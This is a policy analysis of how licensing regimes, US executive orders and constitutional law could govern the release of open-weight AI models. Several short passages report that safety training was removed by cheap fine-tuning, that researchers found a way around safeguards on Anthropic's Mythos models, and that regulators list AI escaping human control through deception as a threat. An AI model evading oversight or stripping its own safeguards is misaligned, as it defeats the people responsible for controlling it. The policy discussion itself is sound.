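In Europe, crossing the compute threshold adds fairly modest obligations. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations has to test it, report serious incidents and protect its systems, but doesn't have to wait for permission. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice emphasizes safeguards and documentation before release because open models are hard to monitor afterward. Under a licensing law, crossing the threshold would be a much bigger change, because a developer that had never needed a license would suddenly need one and have to meet all its conditions.

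The limit on paid products is hard to defend on safety grounds. Selling support for a model doesn't make the model more dangerous, and open developers need income. Without the limit, though, large companies could call a commercial product open source and escape rules that their rivals follow.

Lawmakers also have to define openness. Under Singapore's guidance on generative AI, an open-source model should come with all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain it, according to Qiu and colleagues. Many companies, however, call a model open even if they restrict commercial use. A strict definition suits projects like EleutherAI's but excludes most of the best-known open models. Lawmakers would need a looser definition to cover those models, including the ones whose weights worry regulators most.

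SB 1047 would have missed some changes made after a model's release, and EU guidelines have the same gap. Under the guidelines, people who modify a model become responsible for it only if the change is significant, and Gomes objects that the most dangerous changes are far too small to count. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

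Since 2023, researchers led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have circulated a model AI law that would require a permit for AI on a "negative list" of risky types. The 2024 version would also reduce or waive the legal liability of people who give away open-source AI, if they follow national standards for managing its risks. That relief concerns liability, so an open model on the negative list would apparently still need a permit.

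### How exemptions affect what companies publish

An exemption also gives companies a reason to publish models they would otherwise keep closed. Qiu and colleagues study this with a game between two companies. A generalist has already built a general-purpose model, and a specialist may fine-tune it for a particular job. The regulator chooses an openness threshold, θ, on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and a penalty, p, for staying below it. The penalty can represent the cost of complying with rules that open models are exempt from, such as a license requirement.

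The two companies first agree on how to share the revenue. The generalist then decides how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. If the generalist chooses openness ω, its payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω)) × a₁ − a₀ω − c × a₁(1 − ω) − p (only if ω is below θ)

Here a₀ is the quality of the original model and a₁ is its quality after fine-tuning, which also determines revenue. The generalist's agreed share of the revenue from a closed model is δ, the reputation it gains from openness is ε, and the cost of running the model is c. If the generalist opens its model, it therefore loses sales and takes on some documentation and safety work, but it saves money on servers and improves its reputation. Openness also makes the specialist's work cheaper.

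The generalist opens the model just enough to qualify for the exemption once the penalty reaches

p = θ × (δ + a₀/a₁ − ε − c) × a₁

Suppose the regulator sets θ at 0.2, the companies split revenue equally, ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01. If fine-tuning hardly changes the model's quality, a penalty of about 0.27 is enough to make a developer open a model of quality 1. For a model of quality 5, the penalty must be 1.34, because the developer has five times as much revenue to lose. A fixed penalty just large enough to open weak models will therefore leave strong ones closed.

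Qiu and colleagues find that a rule's effect depends on the quality of the original model and on the levels of the threshold and penalty. If the original model is weak, the right rule can leave both companies better off, because the specialist improves the model enough to pay for the generalist's extra effort. If the original model is stronger, the rule can still produce a better final product, but the specialist gains at the generalist's expense. If the penalty is too low for the threshold, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, so both companies lose and the model is no more open. If the threshold and penalty are both very high, the generalist may withdraw the model. Qiu and colleagues suggest scaling the penalty to the model's quality or running costs.

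The game fits the way companies such as Google release weaker open models alongside stronger closed ones. But it includes only one developer and one specialist, reduces openness to a single number, and leaves out safety risks, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. The last omission matters most for licensing, because a regulator who relied on the game's results would set higher penalties to get developers to publish their best models, which are the ones supporters of licensing most want to keep closed.

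### Approving open releases by a separate test

A licensing law could allow open release but require separate approval for it. The AI Frontiers commentator criticizes proposals in Congress that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King included this idea in a plan they published in April 2024. A developer would have needed a license to deploy a frontier model, and the license would have determined how widely it could share the model. Low-risk models could have been released with open weights, while riskier ones would have been limited to vetted customers or restricted public use. The four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill based on the plan, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, in December 2024, but it expired with that Congress about two weeks later.

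This approach gives up little protection, because the regulator can still refuse a license. Unlike a uniform set of conditions, it also lets open developers get a license without promising to monitor or recall every copy. But they depend on officials who may be too cautious, so how the law defines low risk matters a lot. Two frameworks for open models offer possible tests for low risk.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model with ordinary documentation if the risk would be acceptable even after someone removed the model's safeguards or trained it to do harm. For a yellow-zone model, the developer releases it gradually, gives access to vetted researchers, or offers an API while evaluation continues. If a model crosses a red line, such as a specified level of ability in biology or hacking, the developer suspends the release.

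Choosing a zone means considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a well-equipped attacker could get it to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish attackers by their resources, but they recognize that ordinary users can also get the most dangerous versions, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and post the result online for anyone to download.

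The framework works better as a company's internal guide than as a legal test. It relies on a "holistic judgment" and gives no formula for combining the four factors, so a developer and a regulator could both follow it carefully and reach opposite answers, and a court reviewing a refusal would have little to check. Some parts would still work well in a law. Tse and colleagues would give evaluators full access to the weights and have the relevant tests repeated whenever the developer makes a major change to the training data, the tools the model can use, or the form of release. Because the verdict depends partly on society's defenses, a regulator that refused a release should reconsider once those defenses improve.

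Özcan and colleagues also want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. They would like government safety institutes to develop the tests, since formal international standards take too long. As a middle option between open and closed release, they suggest letting verified researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank share sensitive data. Other people could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

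Verified access would preserve much outside research on models that are too risky to publish. It wouldn't help a startup that wants to build a product, and a single leak could defeat it, as happened after Meta shared the first LLaMA with approved researchers. Özcan and colleagues admit that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, and they think the safest outcome may be to leave most of the world without access to them.

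### Comparing a model with what people already have

A regulator could also look at a release's marginal risk, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. This test is easier to pass for open models that trail the best ones. Amazon's Ergo would probably pass, since people can already download a better model from Moonshot.

Tse and colleagues would use the same comparison to decide how thoroughly to test a model. A model well behind the closed frontier would get a simplified evaluation, and one that matches the frontier would get standard tests. A model that surpasses every closed model would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit, and continued monitoring after release. This is a sensible way for a small agency to use its time, though the monitoring could only be indirect.

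How much risk an open model adds depends on what the regulator compares it with. Suppose it matches a closed model that has been on sale for three months. Releasing it doesn't advance what AI can do, but it may still help criminals a lot, because the closed model's developer refuses some requests, watches for abuse and bans customers. Comparing open models with closed ones as they operate, safeguards included, is therefore stricter than comparing ability alone. It also requires regulators to know how well those safeguards work, which companies have an interest in exaggerating.

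Judging only marginal risk also allows the gradual buildup that Wallace and colleagues warned about. If a regulator approves every release that is at most 5% more dangerous than the last, twenty approvals can multiply the danger by 1.05^20, or about 2.7. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing the cumulative trend. A fixed upper limit would be more reliable, but it would require refusing some models that add little to what is already public.

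Foreign developers also complicate the comparison. A regulator might refuse an American company a license in March and grant it in April because a Chinese company had published a similar model in between. That would be consistent with the test, but it would give Chinese developers such as Moonshot considerable influence over what American developers may publish.

### Allowing open release after a delay

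AI Frontiers reports that some researchers want a deliberate gap between closed and open releases, which they call "precautionary friction". A law could require developers to wait a set time after a closed model reaches a given level before releasing an open model at that level. By Raschka's figures, a six-month rule would have delayed Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months and Ergo by about a week.

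A delay harms open models less than a ban and is easier to predict than an official's judgment. Developers would lose some users and prestige, since a model several months old attracts less interest. But researchers and small companies would eventually get the weights, and defenders would have more time to prepare.

A delay doesn't make the model any safer, however. When the delay ends, the weights become public whether or not anyone has prepared. A rule could instead tie the release to specific preparations, such as repairs to widely used software. Z.AI and Thinking Machines favor gradual releases for similar reasons. But such a rule would let defenders control the timing, and a company slow to fix its products could hold up an open model for years.

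If an open developer reaches the frontier first, there is no earlier closed model to count from. The law could instead start counting when the developer offers the model through an API. That would suit a company with servers and paying customers better than a university consortium, which might have neither.

### Limiting duties to copies the developer controls

Lawmakers can remove some of the conflict by changing a few words. Early versions of California's SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and open developers feared that this included copies on other people's computers. Amendments in 2024 limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controls. Meta, for example, would have needed a way to switch off a covered model on its own servers, but not on someone else's computer.

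The same wording works for other license conditions. A developer can guard the weights until it publishes them, monitor customers who use its own API, and correct the copies it runs. California did something similar in S.B. 53, which requires large developers to explain how they protect *unreleased* weights. A security rule worded this way allows open release and still protects against the theft during training that worries Smith and Anderljung et al.

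Once the weights are public, this wording provides no protection. SB 1047 tried to compensate with duties that applied before release. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep a covered model, and versions made from it with modest fine-tuning, from posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. Open developers would no longer have had to make a guarantee they couldn't keep, but they would still have had to consider how other people might modify the model. Many of them continued to oppose the bill for that reason. Because Newsom vetoed it, no court ever decided how much care would have been enough.

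The amendment is still worth copying. It removes conditions that would block even harmless open models, and the law can still deal with dangerous ones through a test before release.

### Registration and disclosure

California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to disclose information rather than get permission. California's main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety plan, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Developers of open models can do this as easily as developers of closed ones, and most volunteer projects and universities are exempt.

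Under a disclosure rule, the state gives up the power to block a release. A company could disclose that its model is good at hacking and publish the weights the same day. California can fine a company that breaks its own safety plan, but the company decides what goes in the plan. The disclosures may still discourage reckless releases because journalists, investors and courts can quote them. Officials can also consult them if they later want stricter rules.

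If necessary, the AI Frontiers commentator would also have developers explain in writing why they decided to release a model, taking known and foreseeable risks into account, in addition to the outside evaluation and the report to CAISI. Officials would get an early "heads up" but could not veto the release.

If legislators want officials to be able to act on notice of an open release, developers have to give it before they publish the weights. A law might require 30 days' notice and let a regulator block the release during that time. For a hosted model, notice on the day of launch would often be enough, because the regulator could still order changes or a shutdown. So even a fairly light rule may have to set an earlier notice deadline for open releases.

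### Regulating chips instead of weights

Gomes would shift most of the regulation to hardware. The main proposal, called FlexHEG, would add a tamper-proof case and a small security processor to AI chips, so the chips could enforce rules and report how people use them. Several chips together could certify that a training run stayed below a compute threshold, without revealing anything else about the model. An open developer could use this certificate to prove it didn't need a license.

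Gomes suggests starting with three rules. Chips would keep a signed record of every large training run. Frontier models would run only as approved copies that users can't duplicate. Chips would also report regularly to a "licensing or oversight authority", and any chip that missed a report would have its abilities restricted.

The rule on approved copies conflicts with Gomes's defense of open weights. Gomes writes that the three rules don't restrict how people deploy models, but if only approved copies of a model can run, people can't freely download and use it. The scheme wouldn't affect smaller open models. For frontier models, it would require permission for each running copy instead of a license for the developer.

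The technology is also immature. In one demonstration that Gomes cites, researchers moved a protected program between machines with a pause of less than a second, but the program had at most 16 kilobytes of data. The weights of the top open models are roughly 60 million times as large. Most protected computing still runs on ordinary processors. In tests on DeepSeek models, graphics chips were on average about 12 times faster.

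Older chips would keep working without any controls. Gomes compares this to leaded gasoline, which governments phased out gradually, and argues that new rules don't need to cover everything at once to be useful. That argument is reasonable for training future frontier models, which will need huge numbers of new chips, but less convincing for misuse of models that are already public, since a few old chips can run them.

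According to Gomes, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposed in 2025 that chips for frontier models should need continuous licensing. Nvidia and TSMC, which design and make most of the advanced chips, would have to cooperate or be forced to. Regulating hardware would mean open developers didn't have to apply for a license for each model, but whoever controlled the chip licenses could still stop them from training or running models.

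### Which approaches help at the frontier

The table compares how each approach would affect an open model several months behind the best closed models and one that matches or beats them.

| Approach | Several months behind | At the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt all published weights | Free to publish | Free to publish, however dangerous |
| Exempt open models below a risk level | Usually free to publish | Needs a license |
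| Approve open releases by a separate test | Approved if safe after tampering | Same test, but harder to pass |
| Judge marginal risk | Usually approved | Little help if the model has new abilities |
| Require a delay | Short extra wait, or none | Published later |
| Limit duties to copies the developer controls | Can meet the conditions | Can meet them, but still has to pass any test before release |
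| Registration and disclosure | Free to publish | Free to publish after disclosure |
| Controls in chips | Largely unaffected | Only approved copies can run |

An exemption for models below a given risk level and a marginal-risk test mainly help models that trail the frontier. Most open models do, and a law without these provisions would burden thousands of developers for little benefit. But both provisions give less relief as open models catch up, and the best open models are now only a few months behind.

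A blanket exemption and a disclosure law protect open models at the frontier only because the government gives up the power to stop a release. A legislator who thinks some models should never be public can't accept either policy. Delaying release leaves the government some control over timing, which is useful if a few months are enough to prepare.

A licensing law would leave the most room for open frontier models if it limited developers' duties to the copies they control and required testing each model as if someone had already removed its safeguards. A model could then be among the best at mathematics or translation and still qualify for open release if it was weak at hacking and biology. But general-purpose models are rarely that uneven, and GLM-5.2's results suggest that hacking ability tends to accompany other abilities. No law can make a freely downloadable model recallable, so legislators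 have to decide whether the benefits of a model that is also good at hacking justify its open release.

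## Finding the legal authority: why the 2023 US executive order left licensing out

A government needs legal authority to impose a licensing rule. In the United States that authority comes from Congress, which had not passed any of the 2023 licensing proposals when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30 of that year. The order was about 20,000 words long and consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies. It required developers of the largest models to report their work but not to get permission for it.

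### What the order required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied its main safety provisions to "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses, which made sense for open models because users can remove the safeguards.

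A company developing such a model, or intending to, had to give the government "information, reports, or records" on an ongoing basis. It had to describe its training plans, how it protected the training run from attackers, who held the weights, and how it guarded them. It also had to provide the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways to make a model do harm. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

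Until the Commerce Department issued its own definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, enough to pass the general threshold in about 12 days. No existing model had used 10^26 operations. Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, cites an estimate that GPT-4 had used about a fifth as many, and an official's remark that the threshold was meant to catch the next generation of models. The biological threshold was much closer to what open projects could afford. At the price of compute implied by California's SB 1047, a run of 10^23 operations would cost about $100,000.

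None of this prevented open release. A company could have reported that it had published its weights and no longer guarded them. The duty to report on models also applied only to "companies", so a group of volunteers such as the early EleutherAI might not have had to report.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report any foreign customer who rented their computers for a large training run. Foreign firms that resold their services would have to check their customers' identities. Supporters of licensing want much the same reports so that they can be compared with a list of licensed runs, but no such list existed.

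The order called for a public consultation on open weights, citing "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on both and recommend policies. Under a separate provision, the Department of Homeland Security had to report on which models might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and include recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of those models. The order therefore left open the possibility that the department would recommend licensing.

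### What a president can do without Congress

A president can use executive orders to direct agencies only within powers that Congress has already granted, as the policy analyst Divyansh Kaushik explained on an Intel podcast about the order. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI (2024), reviews powers that might support a full system for tracking and licensing AI chips, development and release. It deliberately includes some far-fetched candidates, such as copyright law and the Atomic Energy Act, and concludes that existing law isn't enough. The table lists the more relevant powers and the main difficulty with using each to license open models.

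| Existing power | What it allows | Difficulty for licensing open models |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Collecting information from industry | Gives no power to refuse permission |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Putting some contracts first and allocating scarce resources | Suits chips better than weights, which anyone can copy |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restricting dealings with foreigners in an emergency | Exempts "informational materials", which may include weights |
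| Export regulations | Requiring a license to send technology abroad | Generally exempt published software |
| Conditions on federal funding | Setting rules for contractors and perhaps grant recipients | Don't reach developers who take no federal money |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Shutting down electronic devices in a national emergency | Can't reach copies in other countries |

The order's reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to let presidents secure supplies for national defense. Section 705 lets the government demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department had mostly used it for one-off surveys of industries that matter to the military, and had last surveyed AI in 1994. A permanent duty to report was unusual, and Bullock and colleagues call this peacetime use of the act aggressive.

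Some critics thought the order's use of the Defense Production Act was unlawful. At a House hearing in March 2024, a member from South Carolina called it "quite frankly, illegal" and cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general. One objection was that the act exists to promote production, not to restrict it. Bullock and colleagues found this unconvincing because safety testing is a normal part of making a complicated product. They thought a court would probably find the security flaws of a dangerous new technology relevant to a law about national security. Their defense applies to collecting test results, but it would be much harder to extend to banning a product that fails the tests.

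Bullock and colleagues did find a way a president might try to create a partial license under Title I. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its conditions, or order other companies to prioritize different work over frontier models. They considered this unlikely. No president had used the power to allocate resources since the Cold War, and even during the COVID-19 pandemic the government used Title I to speed up production of masks and ventilators, not to stop anyone from making something.

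Even this plan would have done little to restrict open release. Mark and Scher accept that advanced chips might count as scarce materials but say that model weights can't, because people can copy them at will. A president who read the act as broadly as possible might have controlled who trained a model, but probably not whether they published it.

### Why the order contained no licensing

The order's safety provisions don't explain why they require reports instead of permits. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led work on the order, gave two interviews to POLITICO for its 2023 profile *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, which doesn't mention licensing. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, looked back on the order at a December 2024 event transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) and said the administration had tried to take "a light touch". That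 remark doesn't show whether anyone had considered licenses. Any explanation of why the order left licensing out is therefore partly inference.

The lack of legal authority is the best-supported explanation for why the order left licensing out. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who attended a briefing before the order's release, told Henshall that, according to a senior official, Biden had asked the staff to find every lever and pull them all. The staff then used a Korean War statute just to obtain reports, which suggests that they had no stronger authority for requiring permits. Buchanan said in 2024 that "we have very little control over what companies put out". Outside experts saw the same limit when the order was released. In IEEE Spectrum's *What You Need to Know About Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* (2023), Lee Tiedrich of Duke University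 praised the order as a creative package within the executive branch's reach.

The legal limit wasn't entirely clear, however. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Henshall that the Defense Production Act could also force companies to stop making things. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, thought that would be "a stretch" and might end up in court. The White House may have preferred not to test the question.

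The White House may also have wanted Congress to take the next step. The law firm Mintz (2023) read the order as acknowledging that AI legislation was still needed, and Toner thought it was now up to Congress to act. But wanting AI legislation doesn't necessarily mean wanting a licensing law. The White House also had little reason to expect Congress to act soon. According to the POLITICO profile, the failure of a privacy bill in 2022 had reinforced the idea that Congress couldn't keep up with the internet, which moved technology policy toward the White House.

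Buchanan's "light touch" suggests another explanation, that officials didn't want licensing, whether or not they had the authority to require it. The administration had already relied on voluntary promises from AI companies in July 2023, and Buchanan said it was "wonderful" that private industry had taken the lead. But Buchanan made these remarks a year after the order, while trying to persuade the incoming Trump administration to keep parts of it. In 2023 officials had sounded keener on regulation. Reed wanted to restrain big technology companies, and Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, compared regulation to the brakes on a car in Fortune's *The White House’s top A.I. official says regulation won’t give China advantages* (2023).

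There is less evidence that open-source developers and investors persuaded the White House against licensing. Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor had all published objections by then, and officials could easily have read them. The POLITICO profile says economic officials worried that foreign rules, partly inspired by American ones, would stifle American companies. But it doesn't mention open-source developers, and some of the pressure from industry was in favor of licensing. OpenAI and Microsoft, whose chief executives met White House officials in May 2023, both publicly supported licenses.

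Officials were clearly undecided about open weights, since the order asked the public for advice on them. That explains why the order didn't restrict open models, but it wouldn't have stopped the government from licensing closed ones. The lack of legal authority alone would have been enough to keep licensing out of the order, and a preference for lighter rules may have made that limit easier to accept.

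### Reactions to the order

Narayanan and colleagues sorted AI policies that affect openness into six groups and found that the order drew on all of them except licensing and liability. They concluded that the order was, on balance, good news for people who favor openness. They did not consider the reporting duty "a deal breaker" because all open models were still well below 10^26 operations. They also liked the order's efforts to protect likely targets of misuse, for example by getting companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers, and its plan to give academic researchers more computing power.

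They also had reservations about the order, which required companies to share test results with the government but hardly anything with the public, and contained no exemption for open models. They warned that the register of large training runs might become "a stepping stone" to licensing or liability, because a government that knows who is training large models already has much of what it needs to require permits.

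Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, gave some support to that fear the day after Biden signed the order, when she said companies would have to report their safety precautions so that the department could "judge whether that's enough". The order didn't specify what would happen if the department decided they weren't enough, which Toner called "totally unclear". If a company held back a model because officials were unhappy with its report, the reporting requirement would act as a de facto licensing requirement.

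Opponents of regulation made the complaint more strongly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepted that Congress might set up a permission-based system but thought that doing so by executive order went well beyond normal uses of the Defense Production Act. Cato overstated what the order required. It described companies submitting to tests run by the government, but the reporting section required companies to share the results of tests based on government guidance. Chilson (2024) was more measured, telling a House committee that many of the order's actions merely gathered information or encouraged agencies to use existing powers, but that reshaping the government's role in a whole field was a job for Congress.

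### From reporting to revocation

The Commerce Department had begun demanding reports from developers by January 29, 2024, the day it proposed the rule for cloud providers. It announced the reporting requirement on social media and, as of July, had published no details of what companies had to report. In September it proposed another rule, which would have required large developers to report every quarter.

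The White House had asked whether open models needed special rules. The NTIA report on open weights, released on July 30, 2024, recommended no restrictions for the time being. "We recognize the importance of open systems," said Alan Davidson, the official in charge, in an interview carried by Fortune (2024). BIS later relied on the report for the open-weight exemption in its AI Diffusion Rule.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of the new term, according to a note in Counsel Stack's copy of part of the US Code, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The Commerce Department had not finished its rule on developers' reports by then. Nobody had challenged the reporting duty in court, according to Mark and Scher, so no judge ever decided whether the Defense Production Act authorized it. The order had lasted less than 15 months, and a licensing system created by executive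 order could have disappeared just as quickly.

### Whether an agency would have enough power

A licensing law passed by Congress would be more durable, but developers could still challenge it. Mark and Scher examined the likely arguments in 2025. They support approval rules for AI, so their admissions about the obstacles are more persuasive than their reassurances.

Some of these obstacles come from recent Supreme Court rulings that limit federal agencies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't make power companies shift from coal to other energy sources, because Congress hadn't clearly authorized a change of that size. Under this "major questions doctrine", an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the court told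 judges to stop deferring to agencies' own interpretations of unclear laws.

Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to licensing. A law that only told an agency to promote safe AI would probably not let the agency block an open release. Congress wouldn't have to list every measure, but the text would have to make clear that the agency could restrict the publication of weights. Legislators who wanted the agency to have that power would therefore have to defend it openly, and supporters of open models could fight it before the law passed.

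The agency would also have to give reasons for its rules, since courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious". An ability test that made sense when the agency wrote it could be obsolete a year later, and changing it would take time. A significant new rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment and up to 90 more days in a final review. If both reviews take the full 90 days, the total is 210 to 240 days, plus the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. The agency would also need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act to ask developers new questions. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268.

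The best open models have recently trailed closed ones by about three or four months, so an agency following the normal procedure could still be revising its test when open models gain the ability that prompted the revision. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this procedure, and agencies can already skip public comment when they have "good cause", such as an emergency. But a university or a volunteer project can use the comment period to point out that a rule would be impossible to follow. Large companies have lobbyists and will be heard anyway, so a faster process would hurt open developers more.

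### Free speech and published code

A developer who couldn't get permission to publish a model might argue that the government was censoring speech. The best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, which required a license. He argued that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so the license requirement was a "prior restraint", or official control of speech before it takes place. A federal district court agreed, and in 1999 so did two of the three appeals judges who heard the case. The appeals court then withdrew their opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again, so the opinion is influential but not binding.

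People could read Snuffle's source code, but nobody reads billions of weights to learn what a developer thinks. For this reason, Mark and Scher, like Bullock and colleagues, consider weights easier to regulate than source code. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the form of a program that only a machine can use, and they don't think the *Bernstein* judges protected object code. But they expect courts to protect training algorithms, because engineers write these for one another and discuss them.

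If this argument is right, the law could treat the parts of an open-source release differently. The government might be able to stop EleutherAI from publishing a model's weights but not the code that trained it or a paper describing the method. Other people could then learn from the project, but they would have to pay for the training themselves, which few could afford for a frontier model.

The argument about weights isn't settled. Language models are built to produce language, and the Supreme Court has protected people's right to receive speech as well as to speak. Mark and Scher think that text a person creates with a model probably counts as that person's speech. A developer could argue that blocking the model also blocks all of this text. The government could answer that people can still write what they want with other models, or without one. The Supreme Court hasn't decided which of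 these arguments is right.

A licensing requirement could be constitutional even if publishing weights counted as speech. Courts have allowed the government to license some kinds of expression if the law sets clear standards, requires a prompt decision, lets the applicant go to court and makes the government justify a refusal. These safeguards would help open developers. The AI Frontiers commentator wanted the government to bear the burden of proof as a matter of policy, and under these precedents the Constitution might require it. A licensing scheme that let an agency delay a decision indefinitely would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

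A court would examine a licensing law more closely if it targeted a model's output than if it targeted the model's capabilities. A rule against models that explain how to make a pathogen concerns content, so it would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, a test that few laws pass. A rule against models that break into computers looks more like a rule about function, which the government can defend more easily. Courts have, for instance, upheld restrictions on files for 3D-printed guns. But a general-purpose model may violate both kinds of rule at once, and developers and regulators would then argue about which one was the real reason for refusing a license.

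Mark and Scher think a law could pass even the stricter test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government prohibit a charity from teaching designated terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully. The government didn't have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher argue that an open model with dangerous abilities would help terrorists in a similar way. But the charity wanted to work directly with groups it knew the government had listed, and the court distinguished this from independent speech. A developer who publishes weights for everyone has no such relationship with a terrorist who downloads them, so the precedent is weaker than Mark and Scher suggest.

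A law that kept AI research secret would face a much higher legal barrier than one that licensed models. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it failed to prove the required "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 it won an order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A regulator that refused a license for an American open model could be in the same position if a Chinese developer then published an equally capable one.

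### Due process

Due process is the constitutional requirement that the government act fairly before taking away someone's liberty or property. Mark and Scher discuss it under the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states, but the Fifth Amendment imposes a similar duty on the federal government. They don't expect it to be much of an obstacle to licensing, because building AI models is an economic activity rather than a fundamental right such as marriage. The government would therefore need only a legitimate aim and a rule rationally related to it.

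They advise lawmakers to state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Suppose a company gets a license to train a model, spends $100 million and then can't get a license to publish the weights. The company would have a much stronger claim to a hearing if the law entitled anyone who passed certain tests to release a model than if each stage required a new decision. Open developers would need the law to be clear on this before they start, because a company that can't publish its model may still be allowed to sell access to it, while a university consortium may have no use for a model it can't publish.

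These protections matter only if someone goes to court. Blanchard predicted in 2023 that the companies covered by Biden's order wouldn't sue, because nearly all of them were already cooperating with the government. The same problem arose again in 2026. According to the Eastern Mirror, President Trump's June order on frontier models disclaims "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration already runs the equivalent of a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress.

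## Approving model releases without a licensing law: the United States in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading American AI companies withheld new models from the public until the government agreed to their release, although Congress had passed no licensing law. Officials relied on an executive order, an export-control letter and a request that one company chose to follow. All the models were closed, so it's unclear how this approach would work for open ones.

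### The June order and its disclaimer

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

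The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company can ask whether a model it is still developing is covered. The company can then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. The Washington Times (2026) reports that companies feared the longer period would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and former White House AI adviser David Sacks reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported the order.

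The licensing disclaimer in section 3(c) bars agencies from treating section 3 as authority for a mandatory license to develop, publish, release or distribute a model. The word "publication" presumably covers open weights. But the disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore require a license under export law without contradicting the order's text. A developer couldn't sue to enforce the disclaimer either, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

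Two days after the signing, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wrote in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that the disclaimer had ruled out an "FDA for AI", an idea that had circulated in Washington for weeks. The center also thought the classified test provided a framework for a mandatory system. Narayanan and colleagues had a similar worry about the register of training runs under Biden's 2023 order. The test goes further than a register because it gives officials grounds to object to a particular model.

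### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, even an Anthropic employee working in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the letter to an American company's warning to senior officials. The company said that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, and that users could exploit it to discover unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

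Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, late the same day (Kahn, 2026).

Export law allows Commerce to tell a company privately that a particular transaction needs a license. Just Security explains that Commerce does this fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. Here Commerce applied the method to all foreigners everywhere, and to models that had been free of export controls until then.

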